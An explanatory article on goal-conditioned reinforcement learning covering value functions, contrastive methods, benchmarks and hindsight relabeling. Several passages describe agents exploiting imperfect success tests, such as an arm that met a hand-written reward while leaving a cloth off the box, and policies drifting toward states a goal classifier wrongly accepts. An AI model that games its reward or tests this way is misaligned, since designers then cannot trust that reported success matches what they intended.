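# Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, hindsight relabeling and the exploitation of learned goal classifiers

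## What it means to train an agent on goals

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a single agent learns to bring about any outcome from a large set, on request. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It receives a number (the reward) after each action and gradually shifts toward behavior that collects more reward. Ordinarily, a designer writes one reward for one task, and a new task requires a new reward and usually new training. A goal-conditioned agent takes the goal as an extra input alongside its observations, so the same trained network can push a block to one corner of a table or to another.

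Researchers usually date the idea to Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993), which presented DG-learning (for "distance to goal"), an algorithm for agents whose goal changes while they run. Kaelbling found that learning about one goal carried over well to others. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) credits earlier work by Schmidhuber and Huber, who in 1990 and 1991 fed a visual attention system extra inputs that encoded the current task.

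### States, actions, rewards and values

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a real robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster from camera images alone. Success meant that the mug sat completely within the coaster. The *state* $s$ is the situation at one moment, which here means where the mug, the coaster and the gripper are and how they are moving. The experiment used a camera image in place of the state. An *action* $a$ is what the arm does next, such as moving the gripper a centimeter to the left. The action leads to a next state $s'$ through physics that the agent does not know in advance. The *policy* $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, nowadays almost always a neural network. An *episode* is one attempt from a starting position.

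Suppose the arm receives a reward of −1 after every action that leaves the mug off the coaster and 0 after every action that leaves it on. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1, usually close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.98$, if the mug is off the coaster for the first ten steps and stays on it afterward, the return is about −9.1. If the mug is off for the first thirty steps, the return is about −22.7, and if it never arrives, the return approaches −50. Training favors policies with a high average return, which in this case means policies that push the mug onto the coaster quickly.

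Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the *value* of a state as the total reward the agent can expect from that state under a given policy. The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. A good estimate of $Q$ for the best policy is enough to choose actions, because the agent can take the action with the highest $Q$ in each state. When the goal $g$ is added as an input, the policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ and the Q-function becomes $Q(s, a, g)$. A single learned function of this kind that covers every state and goal is called a universal value function.

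Robot experience is slow to collect, so most goal-conditioned methods use each step many times. They store every transition (state, action, reward, next state, goal) in a *replay buffer* and train the networks on random samples from it. Those samples come from older versions of the policy or from attempts at other goals, so the algorithm must learn about one policy from experience that a different policy gathered, which is called *off-policy learning*. Q-learning, the standard example, can do this because its update uses only the transition and the estimated value of the best action available afterwards, regardless of why the agent chose the original action. Off-policy learning is especially useful with goals because, as *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) observes, the goal influences what the agent does but not the physics. If a mug slides ten centimeters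 when the gripper hits it, it would slide just as far if the same motion had been aimed at a different coaster.

### Goals as conditions on states

Andrychowicz and colleagues attach to every goal $g$ a predicate $f_g$, a function that is 1 when a state satisfies the goal and 0 when it does not. At its strictest a goal fixes the whole state, and then $f_g(s) = [s = g]$, where the square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Most goals fix less. For a point on a plane, the goal may be a value of the horizontal coordinate alone, so that $f_g((x,y)) = [x = g]$ and the vertical coordinate can be anything. In their simulated pushing task a goal is three coordinates for the position of a box, and

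$$f_g(s) = [\,|g - s_{\text{object}}| \le \varepsilon\,],$$

with $\varepsilon$ a fixed tolerance.

They also need a map in the other direction, $m(s)$, which takes a state and returns a goal that this state satisfies, so that $f_{m(s)}(s) = 1$ for every $s$. For the box, $m(s)$ is just its current position. Andrychowicz and colleagues consider this assumption not very restrictive. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, are less comfortable with it, at least when the map must return *the* goal that a state achieves. Many states satisfy "wash up the dishes", and one state of a kitchen satisfies many goals at once. The definition of $m$ still works, since it requires only one goal per state, but somebody has to decide which one. And if goals are sentences while states are camera images, computing $m$ means describing an image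 correctly, which is itself a recognition problem.

With the predicate in hand, the reward from the mug example becomes a formula that covers every goal:

$$r = -[f_g(s') = 0].$$

The agent receives a reward of −1 for each action whose next state $s'$ fails the goal and 0 otherwise. This is a *sparse reward* because it gives no credit for getting closer. *MSPR* (2026), a method for learning from a fixed dataset, still uses this convention. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) describes both this convention and the other common choice, which rewards the agent only when it reaches the goal. Both favor reaching the goal early as long as $\gamma$ is below 1.

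Designers also have to decide whether reaching the goal ends the episode. *A tale of two goals* (2025) contrasts navigating to a position, where arrival may end the episode, with balancing a pole, where the pole has to stay upright until time runs out. Farama's *Push* documents the current version of a widely used simulated pushing task, in which the episode continues after the block arrives and the robot has to keep it there. If the episode ended at first contact with the target, a mug sliding quickly across the coaster would count as a success.

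With a sparse reward, nobody has to guess how the task should be done. But an untrained arm moves mostly at random and hardly ever gets the mug onto the coaster, so almost every reward is −1 and there is little to show which actions are better. *A tale of two goals* notes that this can prevent learning altogether. The best-known solution is hindsight relabeling, which stores an old attempt again under a goal it happened to achieve.

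### Four things that people call the goal

Discussions of these systems use the word "goal" for at least four things, any two of which can differ. The *intended goal* is what the designer wants. The *given goal* is the input $g$ that the agent receives. The *test* is the predicate $f_g$ as a program computes it. The *achieved goal* is the goal that a visited state satisfies, whatever the agent was pursuing.

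| Pair | How they come apart with the mug |
|---|---|
| Intended and given | The designer wants the mug upright on the coaster but gives the agent only three position coordinates. A mug lying on its side can match them. |
| Intended and test | The test tolerates an error of 5 cm. A mug 4 cm off center passes while hanging over the edge of the coaster. |
| Given and test | The agent receives the sentence "put the mug on the red coaster". The test is a classifier whose training photos contained only red coasters, and it accepts a blue one. |
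| Given and achieved | The agent receives the position of the left coaster and pushes the mug onto the right one. |
| Intended and achieved | Somebody moves the coaster after the designer has entered its position. The arm delivers the mug to the old spot, on the bare table. |
| Test and achieved | The mug stands on the coaster, but the gripper blocks the camera and the classifier rejects the image. |

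Three of the four exist as separate objects in standard software. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) released a set of simulated robot tasks in which every observation has separate entries for the desired and achieved goals, and a program can call the reward function with any pair of achieved and desired goals. Farama's *Multi-goal API* still uses this design. The intended goal exists only in the designer's head, and no line of the training program refers to it.

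That makes the six gaps very unequal. A difference between the given and achieved goals is an ordinary miss, which the program can detect and use. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) turns this mismatch into negative feedback for the agent. A difference between the intended and given goals does not affect the reward. In *Push*, for example, the agent observes the block's rotation about all three axes, but the goal consists of position only. This hardly matters for a plain block, but it would matter for a mug of coffee, which could be overturned and still meet the goal. Designers can put rotation into the goal if they anticipate the problem. Plappert and colleagues included it for a simulated hand that turns a block, where success requires an angle within 0.1 radian (about six degrees) of the target.

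### Three ways to test for success

An *exact predicate* is a rule over variables that the program can read directly. Matthews and colleagues adapted the computer game Craftax into a benchmark with 512 such goals, from "collect 1 wood" to "craft a diamond pickaxe", each of which a program can verify from the agent's observation. The designer needs a state that contains the right variables and a condition that somebody can write down, and games and software often provide both. Exact equality is poorly suited to physical positions. *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* (2021) explains that when goals are continuous and the dynamics have some randomness, the probability of hitting a target exactly is zero, so the agent would almost surely never see a success.

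Designers therefore use a *distance with a threshold*, which accepts any state close enough to the target. The designer has to supply a measurement, a formula for distance, and a tolerance. Tolerances vary a good deal. Plappert and colleagues allow 5 cm for pushing a box and an average of 1 cm per fingertip for a hand that has to take up a pose, and when the hand turns a pen they ignore rotation about the pen's long axis. When Andrychowicz and colleagues evaluated their trained policies, they counted a push as successful within 7 cm and a sliding puck within 20 cm. These numbers are judgments about what is good enough, and an agent trained with them learns to meet that standard. The measurement is easy to get in simulation but can be the hardest part on a real robot. Singh and colleagues note that earlier projects had to install thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture for objects,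 and accelerometers on doors.

A *learned classifier*, or goal classifier, replaces the formula with a neural network that estimates the probability that a state satisfies the goal. The designer supplies examples. For the mug, Singh and colleagues provided 80 images of successful outcomes and then answered 25 yes-or-no questions about particular images during roughly 90 minutes of training. A classifier can also capture conditions that no single target state expresses. In another of their tasks, the arm had to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf. A single goal image would have tied it to one slot, but with a classifier it learned to use whichever slot was nearer.

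Tests make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a state or episode that the test accepts although the goal is not reached. A *false negative* is one that reaches the goal but that the test rejects or somebody has labeled as a failure. The terms come from classifiers but also apply to thresholds. If the mug's tolerance is tightened from 5 cm to 1 cm, the test no longer accepts a mug hanging over the edge, but it also rejects one that stands safely 2 cm from the center of a large coaster. During training, a false negative withholds reward from a good push, while a false positive rewards a bad one. Because the agent learns to repeat whatever is rewarded, training tends to move the policy toward cases that a classifier wrongly accepts.

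### Showing outcomes instead of writing rewards

Training an agent on goals rests on the hope that people can show what they want more easily than they can write it down as a reward. There is decent evidence that rewards are hard to write. Andrychowicz and colleagues point to a project on stacking one brick on another that needed a cost function with five fairly complicated terms, each weighted correctly. For draping a cloth over a box, Singh and colleagues tried a simple hand-written reward based on the gripper's distance from its final position. The arm moved the gripper there in a straight line and left the box uncovered. Anyone looking at a photo of the result would have known at once that the arm had failed. Singh and colleagues argue that it is often easier to say whether an outcome is a success than to write a program that does so.

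A test for whether the agent has reached its goal is a reward function. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) define a goal as a pair $(z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact representation of the goal, such as coordinates or an encoded sentence, and $R_g$ is a function that measures whether the agent is achieving it. They call $R_g$ a goal-conditioned reward function and note that engineers supply both parts in the standard setup. Even DG-learning fits this definition, although Kaelbling describes it in a companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, as having an explicitly named goal and no reinforcement function. The algorithm counts the steps until $s = g$, which is a test. This test was reliable because the agent could tell every situation apart from every other.

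Relabeling old experience requires access to the reward function, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need. As Matthews and colleagues point out, relabeling assumes that the program can compute the reward for any stored state under any goal. An ordinary agent only needs to receive rewards for the steps it takes.

So the reply is correct, but it does not refute the hope. With a test on outcomes, the designer does not have to specify a route, and one formula containing $g$ covers every goal position on the table. With a classifier, examples can replace sensors and code. But the test still has to be right wherever the agent might end up, and this is harder to check for a classifier than for a formula. Anyone can read a 5 cm tolerance in a formula and object to it, whereas eighty photographs of a mug on a coaster do not show which of their features the network will treat as success.

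## Value functions that cover every goal

A universal value function has to cover every pairing of a state with a goal. It can take the form of $Q(s,a,g)$ or of $V(s,g)$, the expected return from state $s$ before the agent has chosen an action. For the best possible policy, marked here with a star, the two obey the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a,g) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\,r(s',g) + \gamma\,V^*(s',g)\,\big], \qquad V^*(s,g) = \max_a Q^*(s,a,g).$$

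Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the next states $s'$ that the environment may produce. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the second term is zero when $s'$ satisfies the goal.

The goal $g$ is the same on both sides of the equation, so the agent gets no credit for switching to an easier goal halfway. Each goal is therefore a separate problem, and the equation does not link the value of reaching the left coaster to the value of reaching the right one. Any link has to come from the function a designer chooses to represent $V$ and $Q$.

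### Values in a corridor

Imagine a corridor of ten cells in which the agent moves one cell left or right at each step. The agent is in cell 4, the goal is cell 7 and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose first that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Cell 6 is worth 1, because one step right reaches the goal. Cell 5 is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because a step right gives no reward but leads to cell 6. Cell 4 is likewise worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

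Now suppose that every step that does not arrive costs 1. Cell 6 is worth 0, because the only step left is the one that arrives. Cell 5 is worth −1, and cell 4 is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. The same arithmetic covers longer corridors:

| Steps to the goal | Arrival pays 1 | Each step that does not arrive costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | −1.9 |
| 10 | 0.39 | −6.1 |
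| 50 | 0.006 | −9.94 |
| Goal unreachable | 0 | −10 |

For a goal $n$ steps away, the two columns are $\gamma^{n-1}$ and $-(1-\gamma^{n-1})/(1-\gamma)$. One is a stretched and shifted copy of the other, so both lead to the same choice of action. Conventions differ slightly between papers. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) bases the −1 reward on the state the agent is in rather than the one it moves to, so a goal three steps away has a value of −2.71 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

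At the bottom of the table, a goal 50 steps away is worth 0.006 and an impossible one is worth 0. The errors of a learned value function can easily be larger than this difference, which makes the two goals hard to tell apart. Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99 increases the distant goal's value to 0.61, which is one reason designers keep $\gamma$ close to 1.

The value in the corridor also depends only on the distance between the cell and the goal, so nine numbers describe all 90 pairs of a cell and a different goal cell. A learner can use this regularity.

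### From many value functions to one

An agent could ignore this regularity and learn a value function for each goal separately. The Horde architecture of 2011 does this with a collection of value functions, called demons, each with its own goal. Off-policy learning lets all of them learn at once from the same stream of experience. But Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Universal Value Function Approximators* that a system that learns each function individually cannot use what the goals have in common unless the demons share parameters. It also has no estimate for a goal without a demon.

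Schaul and colleagues proposed a single network $V(s,g;\theta)$ with one set of parameters $\theta$ for all states and goals. The simplest version joins the state and the goal into one long input. Their preferred version has two streams. One network turns the state into a list of $n$ numbers $\phi(s)$, the state embedding, and another turns the goal into a list of the same length $\psi(g)$, the goal embedding. The dot product of the two gives the value:

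$$V(s,g) \approx \phi(s)^\top \psi(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i(s)\,\psi_i(g).$$

Each term multiplies a property of the state by a property of the goal. When Schaul and colleagues represented a four-room maze with $n = 3$, one of the three numbers appeared to separate room corners from room interiors, and the other two together encoded the room.

They trained the two streams in two stages. In the first, they put known values into a table with one row per state and one column per goal, then found a short list of numbers for each row and each column so that the dot product of a row's list and a column's list reproduces the matching entry. This method, matrix factorization, works even if many entries are missing, but it doesn't use any information about what the states and goals look like. In the second stage, they trained $\phi$ to produce a row's numbers from the state and $\psi$ to produce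 a column's numbers from the goal. The networks can then handle states and goals that were not in the table.

The main test environment was Lava World, a grid of rooms with deadly lava blocks and doors that teleport the agent to the next room. With two rooms of 7 by 7 cells, two-stage training was about ten times faster than training the whole network directly on the values. This comparison measures how fast a network learns correct values supplied by the experimenters. It doesn't test how fast an agent could discover those values itself.

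"Universal Value Function Approximators" tested new goals by training on a random half of the possible goals in a one-room Lava World, and got useful value estimates for the other half. A harder test used a four-room maze, with training goals in only three of the rooms. The agent learned to head for goals in the fourth room, but its policy quality was only 24%, on a scale where random movement scores 0 and optimal behavior scores 100%. Even this depended on the network's state and goal streams sharing features, and on the agent having started from the fourth room during training. What the network had learned about that room's cells as states could then carry over to the same cells as goals.

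When there are no correct values to copy, the table has to be built from experience. For the video game Ms. Pac-Man, Schaul and colleagues made each pellet on the screen a goal and trained a Horde of 150 demons. They then built a universal function from 29 of these demons, and its value maps for five other pellets resembled those of the demons trained directly on those pellets. They also tried training without the Horde, applying the Bellman equation to random pairs of a stored transition and a goal. This tended to be unstable because the network was learning from its own estimates while also generalizing across goals. When they restricted the output to $\gamma$ raised to the power of the distance between the two embeddings, the network generalized well after training on about a quarter of the possible pairs, although its behavior was not optimal.

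### The value as a probability

The 0.81 in the corridor can also be read as a probability. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of being switched off after every step that doesn't reach the goal. From three steps away, it takes two such steps before the one that arrives, so it reaches the goal with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Whenever reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the value is the probability of getting there before being switched off. Schaul and colleagues mention this interpretation at the end of their paper, describing the value as a discounted probability of reaching $g$ from $s$.

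If the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal, and every step that ends there gives a reward of 1, the value measures time spent at the goal. Multiplying it by $1-\gamma$ gives the probability of finding the agent at the goal at a random future moment, where nearer moments are more likely to be chosen. In the corridor, an agent that stays on the goal cell collects 8.1, and multiplying by $1-\gamma = 0.1$ again gives 0.81. The two values differ when the agent cannot stay at the goal. For example, a ball that rolls across a target is certain to reach it but spends hardly any time on it.

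For continuous positions, the chance of hitting an exact point is zero, so the useful quantity is a probability density, meaning probability per unit of volume. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020), in *C-Learning*, showed that ordinary Q-learning on relabeled goals does not estimate this density. With a reward of 1 on arrival, its values stay between 0 and 1, whereas a density can be arbitrarily large. In their experiments, the predicted densities consistently summed to less than the correct total of 1. They concluded that it is unclear what quantity this form of Q-learning optimizes.

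### Classifying futures

C-learning gets at the density through a classifier. The program takes a state and action from a recorded episode and draws a random number of steps $\Delta$, ten on average when $\gamma = 0.9$. The state that came $\Delta$ steps later in the same episode becomes an example with label 1. A state drawn at random from all the experience becomes an example with label 0. The classifier $C(s,a,g)$ then learns to tell from the state, the action and the candidate state $g$ which label applies. If it learns this perfectly,

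$$C(s,a,g) = \frac{p_+(g \mid s,a)}{p_+(g \mid s,a) + p(g)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{C}{1-C} = \frac{p_+(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)},$$

where $p_+(g \mid s,a)$ is the density of $g$ among the states that follow $s$ and $a$, and $p(g)$ is its density in the data as a whole.

Suppose the arm is next to the mug and the goal $g$ is to have the mug on the coaster. If $C$ is 0.9 for pushing right, the odds are nine to one, so the mug is on the coaster nine times as often after this push as in the data overall. If $C$ is 0.5 for pushing left, the mug is on the coaster as often after that push as in the data overall. The agent should push right, and it doesn't need to know $p(g)$ to decide, because $p(g)$ is the same for both actions.

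This simple version cannot reuse data for a new policy or another goal, because the later states in an episode reflect the policy and goal the agent had at the time. Eysenbach and colleagues fixed this with a Bellman-style recursion. Any future state is either the next state or a state in the next state's future. The program therefore labels the next state as a positive example with weight $1-\gamma$. It labels a random state as negative, but also counts it as positive with a weight of $\gamma$ times the classifier's odds for that state one step later. If the new policy is likely to reach the random state from the next step, that state counts mostly as a positive example, regardless of which policy collected the data.

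In a small continuous grid with data from the current policy, Q-learning with relabeled goals had more than three times the prediction error of C-learning. With data from another policy, C-learning's error was only 14% lower. On simulated robot tasks, C-learning matched the best earlier methods, and it did clearly better at moving objects with an arm. The arm also learned to let go of an object and grasp it again.

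Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the simple version and gave it the two-stream form, with one embedding $\phi(s,a)$ for the state and action and another $\psi(g)$ for the goal. The score $f = \phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g)$ is the logarithm of the classifier's odds. Contrastive learning is the general name for training embeddings to match in true pairs and differ in random ones. The two networks process a batch of examples together, and each state–action pair serves as a positive example with its own future and as a negative example with the futures of all the others. With a perfect classifier,

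$$e^{f(s,a,g)} = \frac{Q(s,a,g)}{p(g)},$$

so the score ranks actions exactly as a Q-function would. The agent needs no reward function and no separate value learning, only episodes and a policy that picks actions with high scores.

This $Q$ describes the average behavior in the data, where the agent was pursuing many different goals, not the behavior of an agent trying to reach $g$. Choosing actions by it still improves the policy, and collecting new data with the better policy allows further improvement. Eysenbach and colleagues proved this for small problems, but the proof required discarding episodes that would have been much more or less likely under the goal they ended up reaching. Discarding them could hurt performance in practice, so the main experiments kept every episode. Their agent was the only one to learn the hardest task with direct state readings, picking up an object from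 one bin and placing it in another. From camera images, it made progress on that task and on pushing, while the older methods made none on either.

### Why this is not a goal classifier

Both C-learning and contrastive RL contain a classifier that takes a goal as input, but it is different from the goal classifier in the mug example. A goal classifier replaces the reward. It classifies a single state, and people supply its labels. The classifier in C-learning replaces the value function. It takes a state, an action and a second state, and estimates whether the second state lies in the future of the first. Its labels come from the recording and are always correct, because the recording shows whether the second state came later in the episode or from somewhere else.

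When the agent acts on an overestimate from the C-learning classifier, it collects data that helps correct the error. Suppose the classifier overestimates the chance that a push to the right puts the mug on the coaster. The agent pushes right, the mug ends up elsewhere, and the new recording pairs that push with where the mug went. Retraining on it lowers the estimate. But if a goal classifier wrongly accepts a mug beside the coaster, the agent puts the mug there and receives its reward, and the recording contains nothing to correct the classifier.

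This advantage requires the goal to be something the agent can record, usually a complete state or image. The goal therefore can't be "any empty slot on the shelf", and a photograph of a book in one slot also specifies the lighting and the position of the arm. A person still has to choose the photograph, and the method cannot check whether it shows what that person wanted.

### How well agents reach goals now

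For years researchers trained goal-reaching agents with small networks of about four layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Javali and colleagues (2025) used contrastive RL to train networks of up to 1,024 layers in simulation. They kept the deep networks trainable by adding shortcut connections, which carry each block's input past the block. They scored agents by the number of time steps, out of 1,000, spent near the goal.

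| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushes an object (easy) | 308 | 762 |
| Arm moves an object between bins (hard) | 38 | 219 |
| Four-legged robot in a big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid reaches a position | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Humanoids gained the most in relative terms, but the thousandfold gain in the last row starts from a score near zero, and the agent is still away from its goal 94% of the time. Scores often jumped at a particular depth. With 4 layers the humanoid threw itself toward the goal, and with 16 it walked. In a U-shaped maze, agents with 256 layers learned to vault over the wall, which Princeton University's *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning* describes as faster than walking around it. Under the test, this was a complete success because the goal specified only a position, not a route.

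Making networks deeper did not always help. Methods that combine hindsight relabeling with ordinary value learning stopped improving at four layers. Wang and colleagues also trained a deep and a shallow network on the same recorded experience. The deep network did better when a deep agent had collected the data, but both did poorly on data from a shallow agent, which had explored too little. They also found little evidence that depth helps an agent learn from a fixed dataset, where it cannot explore.

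*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is the standard benchmark for learning from fixed datasets. It contains 85 datasets of robots walking through mazes, robot arms handling objects, and drawing tasks. Park, Frans and colleagues tested six methods on it. The best success rates were 96% for a four-legged robot in a medium maze and 12% for a humanoid in a giant maze. For an arm rearranging cubes, they were 68% with one cube, 40% with two, 4% with three and 0% with four.

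Some datasets contain only short trips, so the agent has to join several to cross the maze, which researchers call stitching. In the large maze, contrastive RL fell from 83% with long recorded trips to 11% with short ones. One would expect this drop because the method takes each positive example from a single episode, so it treats distant places that never share an episode as unrelated. Deeper networks may partly compensate when the agent collects its own data. Wang and colleagues trained on starts and goals at most 3 units apart and tested on longer distances. Networks with 4 layers solved only the easiest test goal, 4 units away, while networks with 64 layers sometimes solved the hardest, which required crossing a 6-unit maze.

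Hyeon and colleagues improved the cube results in 2026, reaching 45% with three cubes and 28% with four. They used agents with an upper policy that chooses intermediate goals and a lower policy that reaches them, and changed how the goal is encoded for the lower policy.

### Does a better description of the goal help?

A goal representation is the set of numbers that a network receives in place of the raw goal. Much recent work tries to make these numbers reflect temporal distance, the number of steps between states. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues tested how much this helps in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), using OGBench mazes, where a program can compute the exact distances from the map. They described each goal by its distances from up to 256 landmarks and compared this ideal representation with a learned approximation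 and with random numbers that only gave each maze cell its own label.

In the large maze with the four-legged robot, one standard method succeeded 32.2% of the time with the learned code for the goal, 30.0% with the exact one and 31.9% with the random one. When Sakib and colleagues attached the same kind of random code to the agent's own position, success rose by about 40 points. A version that needs no map, built from sines and cosines of the agent's coordinates, raised it from 32.2% to 83.9%. The network apparently had trouble distinguishing nearby positions of the robot's body, which better information about the goal did not fix. Sakib and colleagues found no such benefit in handling objects or for a simple point moving through a maze, and they did not test camera images.

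The goal code does matter on cube tasks, and Hyeon and colleagues explain why with an example much like the corridor. If the code for a goal is its distance from the agent, $|s-g|$, the network can compute the exact value from it. But goals one step to the left and one step to the right have the same code, so no policy can tell from the code which way to move. The researchers found that codes learned from values alone can lose this kind of information. When they trained the code together with the policy that uses it, success rose from 1% to 28% with four cubes and from 5% to 53% on a cube task with camera images.

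The two studies are compatible. Random labels contain no information about distance, but they are different for every goal cell, whereas $|s-g|$ gives the same value for goals that require opposite actions. An agent apparently needs a goal code that distinguishes goals requiring different actions, but the code doesn't have to encode distances.

### Goals the agent has never pursued

A universal value function returns a number for any goal it is given, but no theorem guarantees that the number is correct. The Bellman equation constrains each goal separately, so training on some goals informs the values for others only if the network treats those goals as similar. This can introduce errors, because two points on opposite sides of a wall have nearly the same coordinates but may be hundreds of steps apart. Wang and colleagues found this error in their 4-layer network, which assigned high values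 to positions that were close to the goal in a straight line but behind a wall. The values from their 64-layer network followed the shape of the maze.

Claims about unseen goals therefore depend on what the agent had not seen: a new pairing of a familiar place with a familiar goal, a new goal between old ones, or a goal in a room where it had never had one. The 24% in the fourth room shows how quickly quality can drop. The value function also assigns values to impossible goals, and these can be falsely high.

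Good generalization also doesn't correct errors in the test that supplies the reward. Suppose the test accepts a mug on the blue coaster when the instruction was to put it on the red one. The value function learns to assign a high value to putting the mug on the blue coaster, and the better it generalizes, the more reliably the agent will put mugs on blue coasters in places where it never trained.

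## Hindsight relabeling: learning from goals reached by accident

Suppose a robot arm is supposed to push a mug onto the left-hand coaster but pushes it onto the right-hand one. It receives a reward of −1 at every step. The attempt is still an example of how to get a mug onto the right-hand coaster, so hindsight relabeling stores it a second time with that coaster as the goal and recomputes the rewards for that goal.

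Kaelbling's DG-learning already used every step to update its estimates for every goal, which is practical when the goals fit in a table. In 2017 Andrychowicz and colleagues published a version for neural networks, hindsight experience replay (HER). It relabels each attempt with only a few goals, usually ones the agent reached during that attempt.

### The algorithm

HER is an addition to an existing off-policy learner such as Q-learning. The designer supplies a reward function $r(s,a,g)$ that a program can call for any goal, the map $m(s)$ from states to achieved goals, and a rule for choosing substitute goals. Training then repeats these steps:

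1. Draw a goal $g$ and a starting state $s_0$.
2. Act for $T$ steps. Choose each action $a_t$ with the current policy, which takes $s_t$ and $g$ as inputs, and add some randomness so that the agent tries new things.
3. For every step, compute the reward $r_t = r(s_t,a_t,g)$ and store the transition $(s_t, g, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$ in the replay buffer.
4. Choose the substitute goals. The simplest version uses only $g' = m(s_T)$, the goal that the final state satisfies.
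5. For every step and every substitute goal, compute $r' = r(s_t,a_t,g')$ and store $(s_t, g', a_t, r', s_{t+1})$ as well.
6. Draw random batches from the buffer and update the networks, treating original and relabeled transitions alike.

Steps 4 and 5 are the only new ones. They are legitimate because the goal influences the agent's actions but not the physics. For the goal $g'$, Q-learning moves the estimate $Q(s_t,a_t,g')$ toward the target

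$$y = r(s_t,a_t,g') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a',g').$$

The original goal $g$ does not appear in this formula, so the transition is as valid a sample for $g'$ as for $g$. This argument applies to individual transitions, but choosing $g'$ after seeing how the episode went can still bias the estimates when outcomes depend on chance.

The learner has to be off-policy for the same reason. Methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) learn only from actions that the current policy chose for the current goal, so they cannot simply swap the goal. Relabeled data is an extreme case even for off-policy methods. Plappert and colleagues point out that ordinary replay data comes from slightly older versions of the policy, whereas relabeling replaces one of the policy's inputs.

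Andrychowicz and colleagues describe HER as an implicit curriculum. An untrained arm nudges a box a few centimeters, so its first relabeled goals are a few centimeters away. As the policy improves, it moves the box farther and the relabeled goals become harder, without anyone planning the sequence. But if the gripper never touches the box, the only goal the arm achieves is the box's starting position. Every relabeled reward is then 0 whatever the arm did, and the agent learns nothing about moving boxes.

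### Four bits by hand

Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the method with a puzzle in which the state is a row of $n$ bits and action $i$ flips bit $i$. The agent gets −1 for every step that does not produce the target row. Take four bits, a start at 0000 and the goal 1110. The untrained agent flips bit 2, then bit 4, then bit 2 again:

| State | Action | Next state | Reward for goal 1110 | Reward for goal 0001 |
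|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | flip bit 2 | 0100 | −1 | −1 |
| 0100 | flip bit 4 | 0101 | −1 | −1 |
| 0101 | flip bit 2 | 0001 | −1 | 0 |

The original rewards are all the same, so the agent cannot use them to tell which actions are better. After relabeling with the final state, 0001, the last step counts as a success. If reaching the goal ends the attempt and $\gamma = 0.9$, the Q-learning updates work backward from that step. Flipping bit 2 in state 0101 is worth 0. Flipping bit 4 in state 0100 is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, and flipping bit 2 in state 0000 is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. All three values are correct for the goal 0001. The agent could have reached that goal in one step by flipping bit 4 at the start, which it will learn when it tries that action.

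The states along the way can serve as goals too. The first step is a success if the goal is 0100, and the second is a success if the goal is 0101. These successes all fit one rule, which is to flip a bit where the state and the goal differ. An agent whose network learns this rule can also reach 1110, a state the agent has never visited.

With four bits there are only 16 states, so random flipping would soon hit any target. Thirteen bits give 8,192 states, and fifty give about $10^{15}$. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, and it solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits. With HER, it easily solved 50. Better exploration would not have closed this gap, because no agent can visit more than a tiny fraction of $10^{15}$ states. A reward based on the number of incorrect bits would also make the puzzle easy, but its designer would have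 to know that this number is the right measure of progress.

### Pushing, sliding and lifting

The main experiments used a simulated Fetch robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. The arm had to push a box to a target on the table, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, or pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. Arm movements are continuous, so the agent cannot compare the values of all possible actions. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore used deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), which trains one network to estimate $Q$ and another to output the action that maximizes this estimate.

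In results averaged over five random seeds, DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rarely seen states led to some progress, but only on the sliding task. With HER, the agent solved all three almost perfectly. To help the agent learn to pick up the box, half of the training episodes started with the box already in the gripper. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table instead of in the air.

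HER also helped when the designer cared about only one goal and gave the agent that goal in every episode. But the agent learned faster when the goals varied, so "Hindsight Experience Replay" recommends training on many goals even when only one matters.

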